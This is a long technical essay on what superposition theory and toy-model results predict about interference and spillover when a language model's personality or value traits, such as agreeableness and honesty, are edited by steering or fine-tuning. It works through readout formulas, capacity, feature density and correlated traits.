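# What superposition theory predicts about interference between personality and value features

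## Superposition, interference and the editing of a trait

Superposition is a way of storing information in a neural network in which the directions for different features overlap, yet later computation can still read each feature back. It usually lets a network hold more features than it has dimensions. The overlap also causes interference, meaning that the reading of one feature picks up a share of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), by a group from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, develops the best-known version of the theory using very small networks and artificial data.

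The theory bears on attempts to adjust a language model's character. A developer may want a model to give in less easily to a user who is wrong, which means turning down something like agreeableness, without changing its honesty or diligence. A deliberate change to one trait is a *trait edit*, and any change it causes in other traits or in the model's abilities is *spillover*. If the network stores agreeableness and honesty along overlapping directions, one would expect spillover. But Elhage and colleagues wrote about features such as curves in images and names in text, not about personality, so any conclusion about traits is an inference from their results, and those results can support more than one conclusion.

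### Features as directions

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents the current token and its context as a list of numbers called activations. In mid-sized models, the list has a few thousand entries. One can treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry.

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the text in progress, that the network represents along with an *activation level*, a number for how strongly the property is present. An image model might have a feature for a dog's floppy ear, and a language model might have one for mentions of a particular famous person. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature more exactly. They considered three definitions and tentatively preferred one.

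They were firmer about the format. In a linear representation each feature has a *feature direction*, and the layer's vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the activation level of its feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here xᵢ is the activation level of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. Early evidence for this view came from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

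Later layers need to recover xᵢ from h, and the operation that does this is called a *readout*. The simplest readout is the inner product wᵢ·h, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For two directions of length one, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When all the feature directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, wᵢ·h returns xᵢ exactly. A space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m, and superposition uses this extra room.

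*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) counts a set of features as in superposition only if it meets both of two conditions: each feature overlaps with at least one other, and a single decoder can recover all of them to within a stated error. This definition concerns the features' directions, regardless of how individual neurons respond. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates the difference with two features at right angles. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap and a readout still separates them perfectly.

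### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted a case in which the true features are known, so they made the features up. Their input x is a list of n activation levels. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. S is the *sparsity* of the feature. The complement, 1 − S, is its *density*, the share of inputs on which the feature is active. The network squeezes the n numbers into a hidden vector with only m entries, m being smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input:

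h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ. The same matrix, transposed, does the reading out. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and b holds one adjustable constant, a bias, for each feature. Training looks for the W and b that minimise the squared error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

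where the weight Iᵢ is the *importance* of feature i. It reflects the fact that some features do more than others to improve a real network's predictions.

Everything about interference sits in the matrix WᵀW, a square table with a row and a column for each feature. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ. On the diagonal one finds the squared length of each direction, close to 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if training has dropped it. The off-diagonal entries say how much of feature j turns up in the readout of feature i. Written out for a single feature, the output is

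x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term in the bracket is the signal. The sum is the *interference*, which Shi and colleagues call cross-talk, and the last term is the bias.

Suppose wᵢ has length 1 and an inner product of 0.2 with one other feature's direction, and that other feature is active at 0.5. The interference is then 0.1. If feature i is absent, the readout without a bias is 0.1, a false alarm, and a bias of −0.1 removes the error. If feature i is active at 0.8, the interference raises the readout to 0.9 and the bias brings it back to 0.8. But when the other feature is inactive, the same bias lowers a correct readout of 0.8 to 0.7, so a bias that prevents false alarms can also make active features read too low.

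Two features that are active on the same input *co-activate*. Independent features with a density of 1 per cent co-activate on one input in ten thousand, and features with a density of 50 per cent do so on one in four. The loss shows why this matters. For a version of the model without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues give the loss, up to constants, as

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second grows as their directions overlap, and in this linear model it is never worthwhile to store more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU in place, and on inputs where exactly one feature is active at full strength, the second sum becomes

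Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

so that a negative inner product costs nothing, and neither does a small positive one if the bias outweighs it. As features become sparser, inputs with no active feature or only one come to dominate the total loss, and overlap becomes cheap. In one demonstration with five features and two dimensions, the trained network stored all five as the corners of a pentagon when each was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, whereas fully dense features left room for only the two most important. The bargain depends on features mostly staying out of each other's way.

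### Three features in a plane

Shi and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand. It has three features, a hidden vector with two entries, and a bias of zero. The three feature directions have length one and point 120 degrees apart, so every pair has an inner product of −½.

If feature 1 alone is active, at level t, the three inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so the output is t, 0, 0. A single active feature is therefore recovered exactly at every activation level, even with three features in two dimensions. If all three features are active at the same level, the three arrows cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, because both give the same h. If two features are active at level t, the output is t/2 for each, half the true level, and correctly 0 for the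 third.

A better arrangement would not help much. The survey gives n(n − m)/m as a lower bound on the total squared overlap of n directions of length one in m dimensions, counting each pair in both orders. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1.5, and the 120-degree arrangement meets it.

Errors become more frequent as density rises. If the three features are independent and each has a density of 1 per cent, about one in a hundred of the inputs with any feature active has more than one active, and so comes out wrong. The proportion is about one in ten at 10 per cent density, four in seven at 50 per cent, and nearly all at 90 per cent. Training a network on such dense features would be unlikely to produce this arrangement.

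### Finding a trait direction and pushing along it

In the toy model, researchers can look up a feature's direction in W. They cannot do this for agreeableness in a trained language model, so they estimate a *trait direction* from examples, usually by taking the average activations of text that shows the trait and subtracting the average activations of text that does not. The estimate may not match the direction of any true feature.

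*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes the procedure for altruism in the model Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers paired altruistic and non-altruistic responses to the same questions and had a second model rate each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. They kept the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They then averaged each response's activations over all its tokens and took the mean difference across pairs, which gave one vector per layer. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did much the same for the Big Five personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They extracted a direction for each end of each dimension, such as "nervous" and "calm", using five pairs of opposed instructions and twenty questions for each.

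In the linear picture, where h = x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ, the difference between the two averages is also a sum of feature directions. Each direction is multiplied by the gap between that feature's average level in the first set of texts and its average level in the second, so every feature with a gap contributes. If the instructions for nervous writing raise a nervousness feature by 1 and, as a side effect, a carelessness feature by 0.3, and the two feature directions are at right angles, then the estimated direction for "nervous" has a cosine of about 0.29 with the carelessness feature, even though the two features do not overlap. A measured overlap between trait directions can therefore come from the texts as well as from the way the network stores its features.

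*Steering* edits a trait by adding a multiple of its direction vector v to the activations h at a chosen layer while the model generates text, replacing h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, a model's carelessness score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 2.8 without steering to 83.8 with α at 1 and 96.2 with α at 2.

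A developer can also edit a trait by changing the network's weights, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of the wanted behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also causes spillover from one trait to another. Steering is easier to analyse because the researcher knows exactly what they added to the layer.

### How far an edit spills over

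Let wᵢ be the direction of the trait one wants to change and wⱼ that of a trait one wants to leave alone, both of length one. Before the edit, a linear readout of trait j gives wⱼ·h. Steering adds a times wᵢ, so afterwards the readout gives

wⱼ·(h + a wᵢ) = wⱼ·h + a (wᵢ·wⱼ)

and the change is **a (wᵢ·wⱼ)**, the strength of the push times the inner product of the two directions. The readout of the target trait itself moves by a, since wᵢ·wᵢ = 1. If the steering vector v has some other length, a is α times that length.

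If a push has size a = 5, an inner product of 0 leaves the readout of trait j unchanged. An inner product of 0.02 moves it by 0.1, or 2 per cent of the intended change, and one of 0.6 moves it by 3, or 60 per cent. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation for moral and practical values in discussions of climate policy. It puts the inner products of all its directions in one matrix, where an entry of 0.7 means that a push on one value moves another by 70 per cent as much. Pushing harder increases the intended change and the leakage in the same proportion.

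*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in spaces of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 to 0.020. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore typical of two unrelated directions. A cosine of 0.6 is about thirty standard deviations from zero and needs an explanation other than chance.

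Small overlaps are also easier to filter, at least in the toy model. If trait j has a bias of −0.05 and is inactive, a push of a = 1 at an inner product of 0.02 adds 0.02, but the sum stays below zero and the ReLU removes it. If trait j is already active and its reading is above zero, the full 0.02 gets through. Negative overlaps also change the reading only when the feature is active. In the 120-degree example, a push of 1 along the first direction lowers the other two readings by ½. This has no visible effect if those features are inactive, but one that was active at 0.8 now reads 0.3. The filter therefore protects features that are usually inactive, and it would do little for a trait that affects most of what a model writes.

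Steering removes another protection that sparsity offers. A rare feature seldom interferes because it is seldom active, but a steering vector added throughout a response is present at every token, whether or not the text calls for the trait. The formula depends only on the strength of the push and the angle, not on density or probability. It also doesn't include the cause of the overlap. Spillover of a given size could come from features in superposition, from two traits with something in common, or from a trait direction contaminated by its examples, so spillover alone is not evidence for superposition.

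The formula is exact for a linear readout along wⱼ. It may not predict what the model writes, because the later layers are not linear and may read the trait along some other direction. If they read it along vⱼ, the change is a (vⱼ·wᵢ), which can be larger or smaller. This is a real possibility, since Pan and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, directions fitted to detect a value in a question were almost at right angles to the directions that made the model's answers emphasise it, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. An inner product between two trait directions is therefore best taken as a first estimate of spillover, to be checked against behaviour.

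### Three readings of the theory for traits

Superposition theory's predictions about personality depend on the inner products it leads one to expect between traits, and its best-known results are of limited help in estimating these. Prieto and colleagues point out that research on superposition has mostly used sparse and uncorrelated features. Elhage and colleagues justified sparsity by noting that most tokens in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Agreeableness is different, because a warm tone can run through a whole answer, and honesty is presumably relevant to nearly every factual statement. Traits may also be correlated, as when a patient answer is also a careful one. Elhage and colleagues ran small experiments with correlated features but said that they were far from a comprehensive theory of such cases.

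Measurements of trait directions give mixed results. Feng and colleagues describe their Big Five directions as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), but note an overlap between "nervous" and "careless". *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports learned trait directions that are neither orthogonal nor independent.

Superposition theory could apply to traits in at least three ways. First, traits may be active so often, and matter so much to the text, that training gives each its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Second, traits that occur together may share directions, because overlap between co-active features can improve a readout. Third, a trait may be a collection of many narrower features, and its direction an average over them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) similarly describes the Big Five as aggregates of heterogeneous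 items.

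## The case that traits get directions of their own

A feature that is often active (dense) and matters to the training loss is a poor candidate for superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, says that dense, important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant features together adds less to the loss. If agreeableness and honesty are both dense and important, their directions should be nearly at right angles, and a push along one should barely change the readout of the other. This prediction about traits is still an inference from toy models.

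### How density changes the loss

Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between interference and *feature benefit*, the fall in the loss when the network represents one more feature. The cost of interference depends on how many features are active at once, so they split the loss by that number:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1−S) Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + (1−S)ⁿ Lₙ

S is again the sparsity, and Lₖ is the loss on inputs with exactly k of the n features active, summed over every choice of those k features. L₀ penalises only positive biases, since any output above zero is an error when no feature is active. L₁ covers inputs with one active feature, where the ReLU removes any negative interference. From L₂ onwards, active features also interfere with each other, which the ReLU does little to prevent, and the interference from several features can add up.

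With five independent features at a density of 0.05, 77 per cent of inputs have no active feature, 20 per cent have one and about 2 per cent have more. At a density of 0.6, 91 per cent have more than one. The loss terms for these inputs, L₂ onwards, are therefore negligible when features are sparse but make up nearly the whole loss when features are dense.

Elhage and colleagues saw the effect in a model with 20 features and five dimensions, in which each feature was 70 per cent as important as the one before. When all the features were dense, the model represented the five most important at right angles to one another and did not represent the rest. As the features were made sparser, superposition appeared first among the less important ones and gradually reached the most important. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

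### Two features competing for one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues fixed one feature's importance at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, where the network either ignores the second feature, stores both features in opposite directions, or gives the second feature the only dimension and ignores the first. Their calculations for these arrangements show a sharp switch between them as density and importance change.

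Shi and colleagues work through a version with binary features, each independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). In the shared arrangement, the hidden entry is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readouts are correct unless both features are present. In that case h is zero, so both readouts are zero, an error of 1 on each. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature exactly and always outputs zero for the second, the expected squared error is p. Sharing has the lower error when 2p² < p, which means p is below one half.

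At p = 0.01, sharing a direction gives an error of 0.0002, while dropping the feature gives an error of 0.01, fifty times as large. At p = 0.6, sharing gives an error of 0.72 and dropping gives 0.6. The shared readout then has larger errors than a constant guess at the feature's average.

A network with biases can make that constant guess for a feature it has dropped, as Shi and colleagues note. Outputting the mean, p, lowers the loss from dropping the feature from p to the variance p(1 − p), and sharing then gives a lower loss only below p = 1/3. This comparison favors dropping a little, because only the dropping arrangement is allowed a bias. If the shared arrangement also has biases, and its two directions can shrink to fit them, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping at every density below one half. At p = 0.4, the total loss is about 0.22 with sharing and 0.24 with dropping. Above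 one half, an opposed pair of equal length can at best match the loss from dropping.

The boundary depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, again without biases. The loss is (1 + I)p² if the features share a dimension, Ip if the network drops the second feature, and p if it drops the first. At a density of 0.3, sharing gives the lowest loss when I is between about 0.43 and 2.33. Below that range, the network represents only the first feature, and above it, only the second. At a density of 0.6, sharing is never best, and the network represents only the more important feature.

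The argument gets stronger with a second dimension. Elhage and colleagues also considered three features in two dimensions. One option is to store two features as an opposed pair and give the third its own dimension. For binary features of equal importance, an opposed pair adds a loss of twice the product of its two densities. If one feature has a density of 0.5 and the other two have 0.02, pairing the two rare features adds a loss of 0.0008, while pairing the dense feature with a rare one adds 0.02, so the loss is lower when the dense feature has its own dimension.

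One result seems to count against separate directions. In a comment published alongside the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension, ignoring biases. When both features were dense and important, he found a regime in which their directions were nearly identical rather than opposed, each with a weight of about 1/√2. He called this the "confused feature" regime, and it occurs even though the features are uncorrelated.

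Density alone does not guarantee that features get separate directions. In the binary example, if both weights are 1/√2, each readout returns the average of the two features. This is correct when both are present or both absent, and off by 1/2 when only one is present. The expected loss is p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 that is 0.24, far below the 0.72 for opposite directions and the 0.6 for dropping one feature.

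I think the regime is a weaker objection for traits than it seems. In the same example, adding a bias for the dropped feature lowers the loss from dropping it to 0.24, so merging the two features no longer has an advantage. If one feature is also twice as important as the other, merging them with equal weights gives a loss of 0.36, while dropping the less important one still gives 0.24. The problem also arises only when two features have just one dimension available between them. A layer with thousands of dimensions could give two dense traits one each, provided that they take priority over everything else the layer has to store.

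### When one feature becomes denser

The examples so far either give all features the same density or involve very few features. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features in two dimensions at a density of 0.05, which produced a regular pentagon. They then changed the density of only one feature. When they made it denser, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it sparser, they moved closer. Once it was sparse enough, the pentagon collapsed, and the network dropped the rare feature and stored the other four in two pairs of opposite directions.

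This is the most direct evidence that a network gives a feature more room as its density rises. But the experiment starts from features absent from 95 per cent of inputs, which makes them far less common than a trait that affects most of a conversation. It is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, varied the density of all five features at once and trained eight networks for each of four scenarios. When the most important features were also the densest, they got dedicated dimensions, while the less important ones shared dimensions or were not stored. When the most important features were the sparsest, every stored feature was in superposition. Surprisingly, when all features were equally important, the network failed to store the few densest ones.

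A reader of Jain's post suggested that dense features are the hardest to accommodate, and a small calculation with binary features supports this. Suppose a network has two dimensions for one feature with a density of 0.9 and four with a density of 0.1, and it guesses the mean of any feature it drops. If the dense feature gets its own dimension, two of the rare features can share the other as an opposed pair and the network drops the remaining two, for a total loss of 0.20. If the network drops the dense feature instead, all four rare features fit as two opposed pairs, and the loss is 0.13. If the dense feature had a density of 0.5, dropping it would give a loss of 0.29, which is more than 0.20, so it would keep its dimension. At a density of 0.9, it would need to be about 1.8 times as important as each of the others to keep its dimension.

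A trait therefore has to be both dense and important to get its own direction, and it is less certain that traits are important than that they are dense. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a report on similar small networks, points out that importance in a full-scale model is a feature's effect on the loss, which for a language model means how much it helps predict the next token. How much people care about a model's honesty has no bearing on how much room training gives to honesty. A formal or friendly tone probably affects the choice of words in almost every sentence, whereas a false statement and a true one can differ by a single word. Tone could therefore easily be more important than honesty by this measure, and a dense trait that hardly helps prediction might get no direction.

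### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the *capacity* of a feature as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, the capacity is 1. Each feature in an opposed pair has a capacity of ½, each of three directions at 120 degrees has ⅔, and each corner of a regular pentagon has ⅖. For independent features of equal variance, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between the true activation level and a linear readout along wᵢ. A feature with a capacity of ½ is thus one whose linear readout captures half of its variance.

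The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions. Thirty traits with a capacity of 1 each would take up less than 1 per cent of a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and everything else could share the rest. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when the capacities add up to the full number of dimensions, the features fall into blocks, with interference inside each block and none between blocks. A feature with a capacity of 1 forms a block by itself, so a handful of dense features could overlap with nothing while thousands of rare features in the same layer are in heavy superposition.

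Capacity also limits spillover. If all directions have length one and a trait has a capacity of 0.95, its squared overlaps with all other features add up to about 0.053. In the worst case, one other feature accounts for the whole total, and its cosine with the trait is 0.23. If the total is spread evenly over a thousand features, each cosine is 0.007.

How training divides the budget depends on whether extra capacity brings diminishing or increasing returns. With diminishing returns, the loss is lowest when many features have a fraction of a dimension each, since the first fraction helps most. With increasing returns, a half-stored feature is a waste, and it pays to store some features completely and drop the others. Scherlis and colleagues worked out which case applies in a toy model that computes a weighted sum of squares, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², with too few neurons. The weight vᵢ plays the part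 of importance. The features are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how badly the network represents the features, and the second measures interference. The number k is the features' *kurtosis*, which is the average fourth power of their distance from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is high for a quantity that usually stays near its average but occasionally moves far from it, as a rare feature does. As k grows, interference matters less relative to the first sum.

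The threshold is k = 3. Above it, the most important features get a dimension each, features of middling importance share dimensions, and the least important get none. At or below it, returns no longer diminish, and the best solution fully stores as many of the most important features as there are dimensions and ignores the rest.

A binary feature with density p has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is 3 or less for densities between about 0.21 and 0.79. The table lists kurtosis alongside the costs from the two-feature example.

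| Density p | Sharing, 2p² | Dropping one, output zero | Dropping one, output the mean | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 98.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 8.1 |

The two models give different results at a density of 0.3, where sharing is still beneficial in the first but not in the second. They set the network different tasks, so there is no reason to expect the same boundary. Shi and colleagues caution that the kurtosis threshold is specific to one loss and is not a general law about sparse features. The qualitative pattern does carry over. Scherlis and colleagues trained both their own model and that of Elhage and colleagues with three activation functions. In each case, mild sparsity gave a sharp change from ignored to fully stored, while stronger sparsity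 gave a region of sharing.

The boundary also depends on how a trait varies when it is active. Scherlis and colleagues consider a feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise equally likely to take any level between −a and a. Warmth might behave this way if negative levels stood for coldness. The feature's kurtosis is 9/(5p), which equals the threshold of 3 at a density (p) of 0.6 and is lower at higher densities. If the active levels follow a normal distribution instead, the kurtosis is 3/p, which reaches 3 only when the feature is always active. At that point, if the features are equally important, every way of using the full budget is equally good, so the theory doesn't predict whether such traits share directions.

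The case for giving traits separate directions depends mainly on their density, or how often they are active, because importance alone may not be enough. In Scherlis and colleagues' model with six features and three dimensions, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension however sparse it is. But in a model of the same size, Elhage and colleagues found features in superposition even when one was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, though not with six features in five dimensions. A trait that is important but rarely active could therefore still share a direction when the layer is crowded.

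### Traits that hardly ever change

In the table, the kurtosis at a density of 0.9 is back at 8.1, the same as at 0.1. This makes the table awkward to apply to character, because a trait can be too constant for the argument to work.

In the extreme case, a trait is always present at the same level, so it has no variance and the network has nothing to read from the input. A bias can supply the right output every time, and the trait needs no direction. Jake Ward suggested something like this in reply to Jain. If a feature is present in nearly every input, he argued, the network may store it in the bias, and the feature's *absence* becomes the rare event. Jain agreed that this might be part of the explanation, but pointed out that the densest features disappeared only when all features were equally important.

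A binary feature contributes xw to the layer, where x is its activation level and w is its direction. This equals w − (1 − x)w. The first term is constant and can go into a bias. The second is a feature with the opposite direction that is active whenever the original is not. If honesty is present in 95 per cent of statements, it is therefore equivalent, apart from a constant, to dishonesty with a density of 5 per cent. That feature has a kurtosis of about 18, and the theory would allow it to share a direction with other rare features. Whether a trait counts as dense thus depends partly on whether one measures its presence or its absence.

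A bias captures a trait less well when the trait varies in degree. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. If the feature is always active, guessing 0.5 every time removes three quarters of the squared error from always guessing zero. The remaining quarter comes from variation in the feature's value, which a bias cannot track. A model that is always polite, but more polite in some replies than in others, would therefore still benefit from a politeness direction.

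How much a trait varies also depends on the stage of training. A language model first learns from text by many writers, who differ in traits such as kindness and care. A trait that is fixed within one document therefore varies across documents, and this variation affects the loss. Later training to act as an assistant may keep the model's own traits much closer to constant, but it starts from a network that already has directions for telling writers apart. Many of these directions probably survive, though none of the toy models include a second stage of training. The objection is therefore strongest for traits that were nearly universal in the original text, and weaker for traits that only the assistant shows all the time.

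### Dense directions in trained language models

Some evidence that real language models reserve particular directions for dense information comes from *sparse autoencoders*. These are second networks that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents. The method assumes that most latents will be inactive most of the time, but some fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens, and it was unclear whether these were a flaw of the method.

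Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They removed the part of the layer 25 activation space spanned by an autoencoder's dense latents, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder did learn dense ones. The dense signals are therefore in the model's activations and occupy an identifiable part of the space.

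Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that because these autoencoders' latents cannot go below zero, the autoencoder has to split one dense variable into a positive and a negative half. The pairs disappear when latents can take either sign. Each pair thus appears to describe one quantity that varies in both directions along a single line, so the pairs do not seem to be evidence that dense features share a line, as the opposed pairs of the toy model do.

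Several of the dense signals that Sun and colleagues could identify are needed nearly everywhere, such as a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. They suggest that the model may keep position in a consistent direction because it is always relevant to the next token. Agreeableness or tone might get a consistent direction for the same reason, but Sun and colleagues' categories include no personality trait.

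Sun and colleagues also describe a category of dense pairs in the middle layers, some of which seemed to track whatever the text was currently about, with a different meaning in each text. They steered the model along these directions and asked another model which of two topics the output matched. For the pairs that responded best, the second model rated 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the topics came from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. A dense direction can apparently be reused for different content. If any trait worked like this, a direction measured in one kind of conversation could represent the trait poorly in another, even if it overlapped with no other trait.

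### Traits that appear together

Most of these arguments assume that features are independent, which traits are unlikely to be. Elhage and colleagues tested correlated features by making sets of them switch on and off together, while the level of each feature in a set still varied independently. They give the example of an image model, where fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do windows, doors and corners.

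"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes a larger toy model with two sets of features, where the features in each set are active together. The model learned what the paper calls a "local almost-orthogonal basis". The network as a whole was in superposition, but the directions within each set were nearly at right angles, and the overlaps fell between features from different sets. This arrangement reduces interference because overlapping features interfere only when they are active together, which happens less often for features from different sets.

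If the same holds for traits, it supports separate directions in the cases that worry developers most. Agreeableness, honesty and diligence can all be active in a single answer, so training would tend to give them separate directions. An edit to agreeableness would then leave honesty unchanged, and any interference would affect features that appear in quite different texts. Those features would mostly be inactive during the conversation, and their biases could filter out a small amount of interference. Elhage and colleagues made the finding conditional on real networks behaving the same way, and they doubted that local bases would be enough to support claims about a model's behaviour across all inputs.

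Toy-model results suggest that two traits don't share a direction merely because they matter on different occasions, such as patience in teaching and brevity in emergencies. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tested networks with 20 independent features in ten dimensions, where only one half of the features counted towards the loss on each input. The networks stored about 16 to 18 features, the same as when importance was fixed, and features from different halves overlapped no more readily than features from the same half. An unimportant feature that is active still disturbs the readout of an important one. The network stored all 20 features, with no interference inside either half, only when the features of one half were absent while the other half was active.

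Patience and brevity would therefore have to be mutually exclusive, not just useful at different times, to share dimensions with little interference. However, traits that are active together stay separate only if there are enough dimensions. When there are too few, the networks of Elhage and colleagues place correlated features close together or merge them.

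## The case that traits which occur together share directions

If correlated traits share a direction because a layer has too few dimensions to give each its own, editing one trait also changes the others. But sharing can also make a readout more accurate. If patience and care nearly always appear together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, so a readout for either trait can benefit from picking up both. On this reading, traits overlap because they appeared together in the training text.

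### How co-activation changes the cost of overlap

Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks arrange correlated features in one of three ways, depending on how much room there is. With enough room, the features get directions at right angles, as in the locally orthogonal sets of their larger toy model. With less room, the directions lie as close together as possible, so that the features interfere positively. With too little room even for that, the features collapse into a *merged component*, a single direction that stores what they have in common.

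Features that exclude each other follow the opposite pattern. The researchers simulated them by allowing at most one feature in a set to be active on any input. The trained networks tended to let these features interfere, especially through a negative inner product. By analogy, a language model might store bluntness and tact along opposite directions, but researchers would have to measure real models to learn whether they treat opposed human values this way.

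The readout formula explains both patterns. Suppose two directions of length one have an inner product of −0.5. If the features are never active together, the overlap causes no error, because whenever one is active, the readout of the other is negative and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. But if both are active, at levels of 0.8 and 0.6, the readouts drop to 0.5 and 0.2. Doubling the squared length of both directions restores the average but gives 1.0 and 0.4, which exaggerates the difference between the features. With an inner product of +0.5, the network can instead shrink the squared lengths to two thirds, which gives readouts of 0.73 and 0.67. These are much closer to the true levels, although the difference between the features shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.07.

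### Two traits and one dimension

The example of two binary features in one dimension, which Shi and colleagues worked out for independent features, extends to correlated traits. Let each trait be present with probability p, and let both be present together with probability q. Opposite directions still fail only when both traits are present, so their expected error is now 2q instead of 2p², while dropping one trait still costs p. Sharing is therefore the better choice only if

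2q < p, or q < p/2

This means when one trait is present, the other must be present less than half the time. Independent traits, for which q = p², meet the condition at any density below one half, which is the earlier result. Playfulness and formality might meet it at a somewhat higher density, and warmth and politeness might fail it at a low one. Two traits that are each present in more than two thirds of texts can never meet it, because they must occur together too often.

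The network can also merge the traits, as in the "confused feature" regime, so that each readout is the average of the two activation levels. The expected error is then p − q, because the average is wrong only when exactly one trait is present. The table compares the three arrangements at a density of 0.4.

| Both present, q | Correlation | Opposite directions, 2q | Dropping one, p | Merging, p − q |
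|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

Opposite directions work best for traits that rarely occur together, but traits that often do are better merged. When q reaches p/2, opposite directions are no longer better than dropping a trait, and merging already has half their error.

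The table makes merging look better than it should, because it leaves out biases, which would help the other two arrangements but not merging. With a bias, dropping a trait gives an error of p(1 − p), and merging is better whenever q exceeds p², that is, whenever the traits are positively correlated. If the alternative is an opposed pair with biases and adjustable lengths, merging needs a stronger correlation to have the lower error. The threshold is about 0.27 at a density of 0.1 and about 0.04 at a density of 0.4. So if two dense traits have only one dimension available, even a very weak tendency to appear together makes merging the better choice.

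### How correlated pairs collapse

Elhage and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in a network with six features in three correlated pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together, but their strengths varied separately. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged their directions in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became less sparse, the pairs gradually collapsed into their principal components, until the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis.

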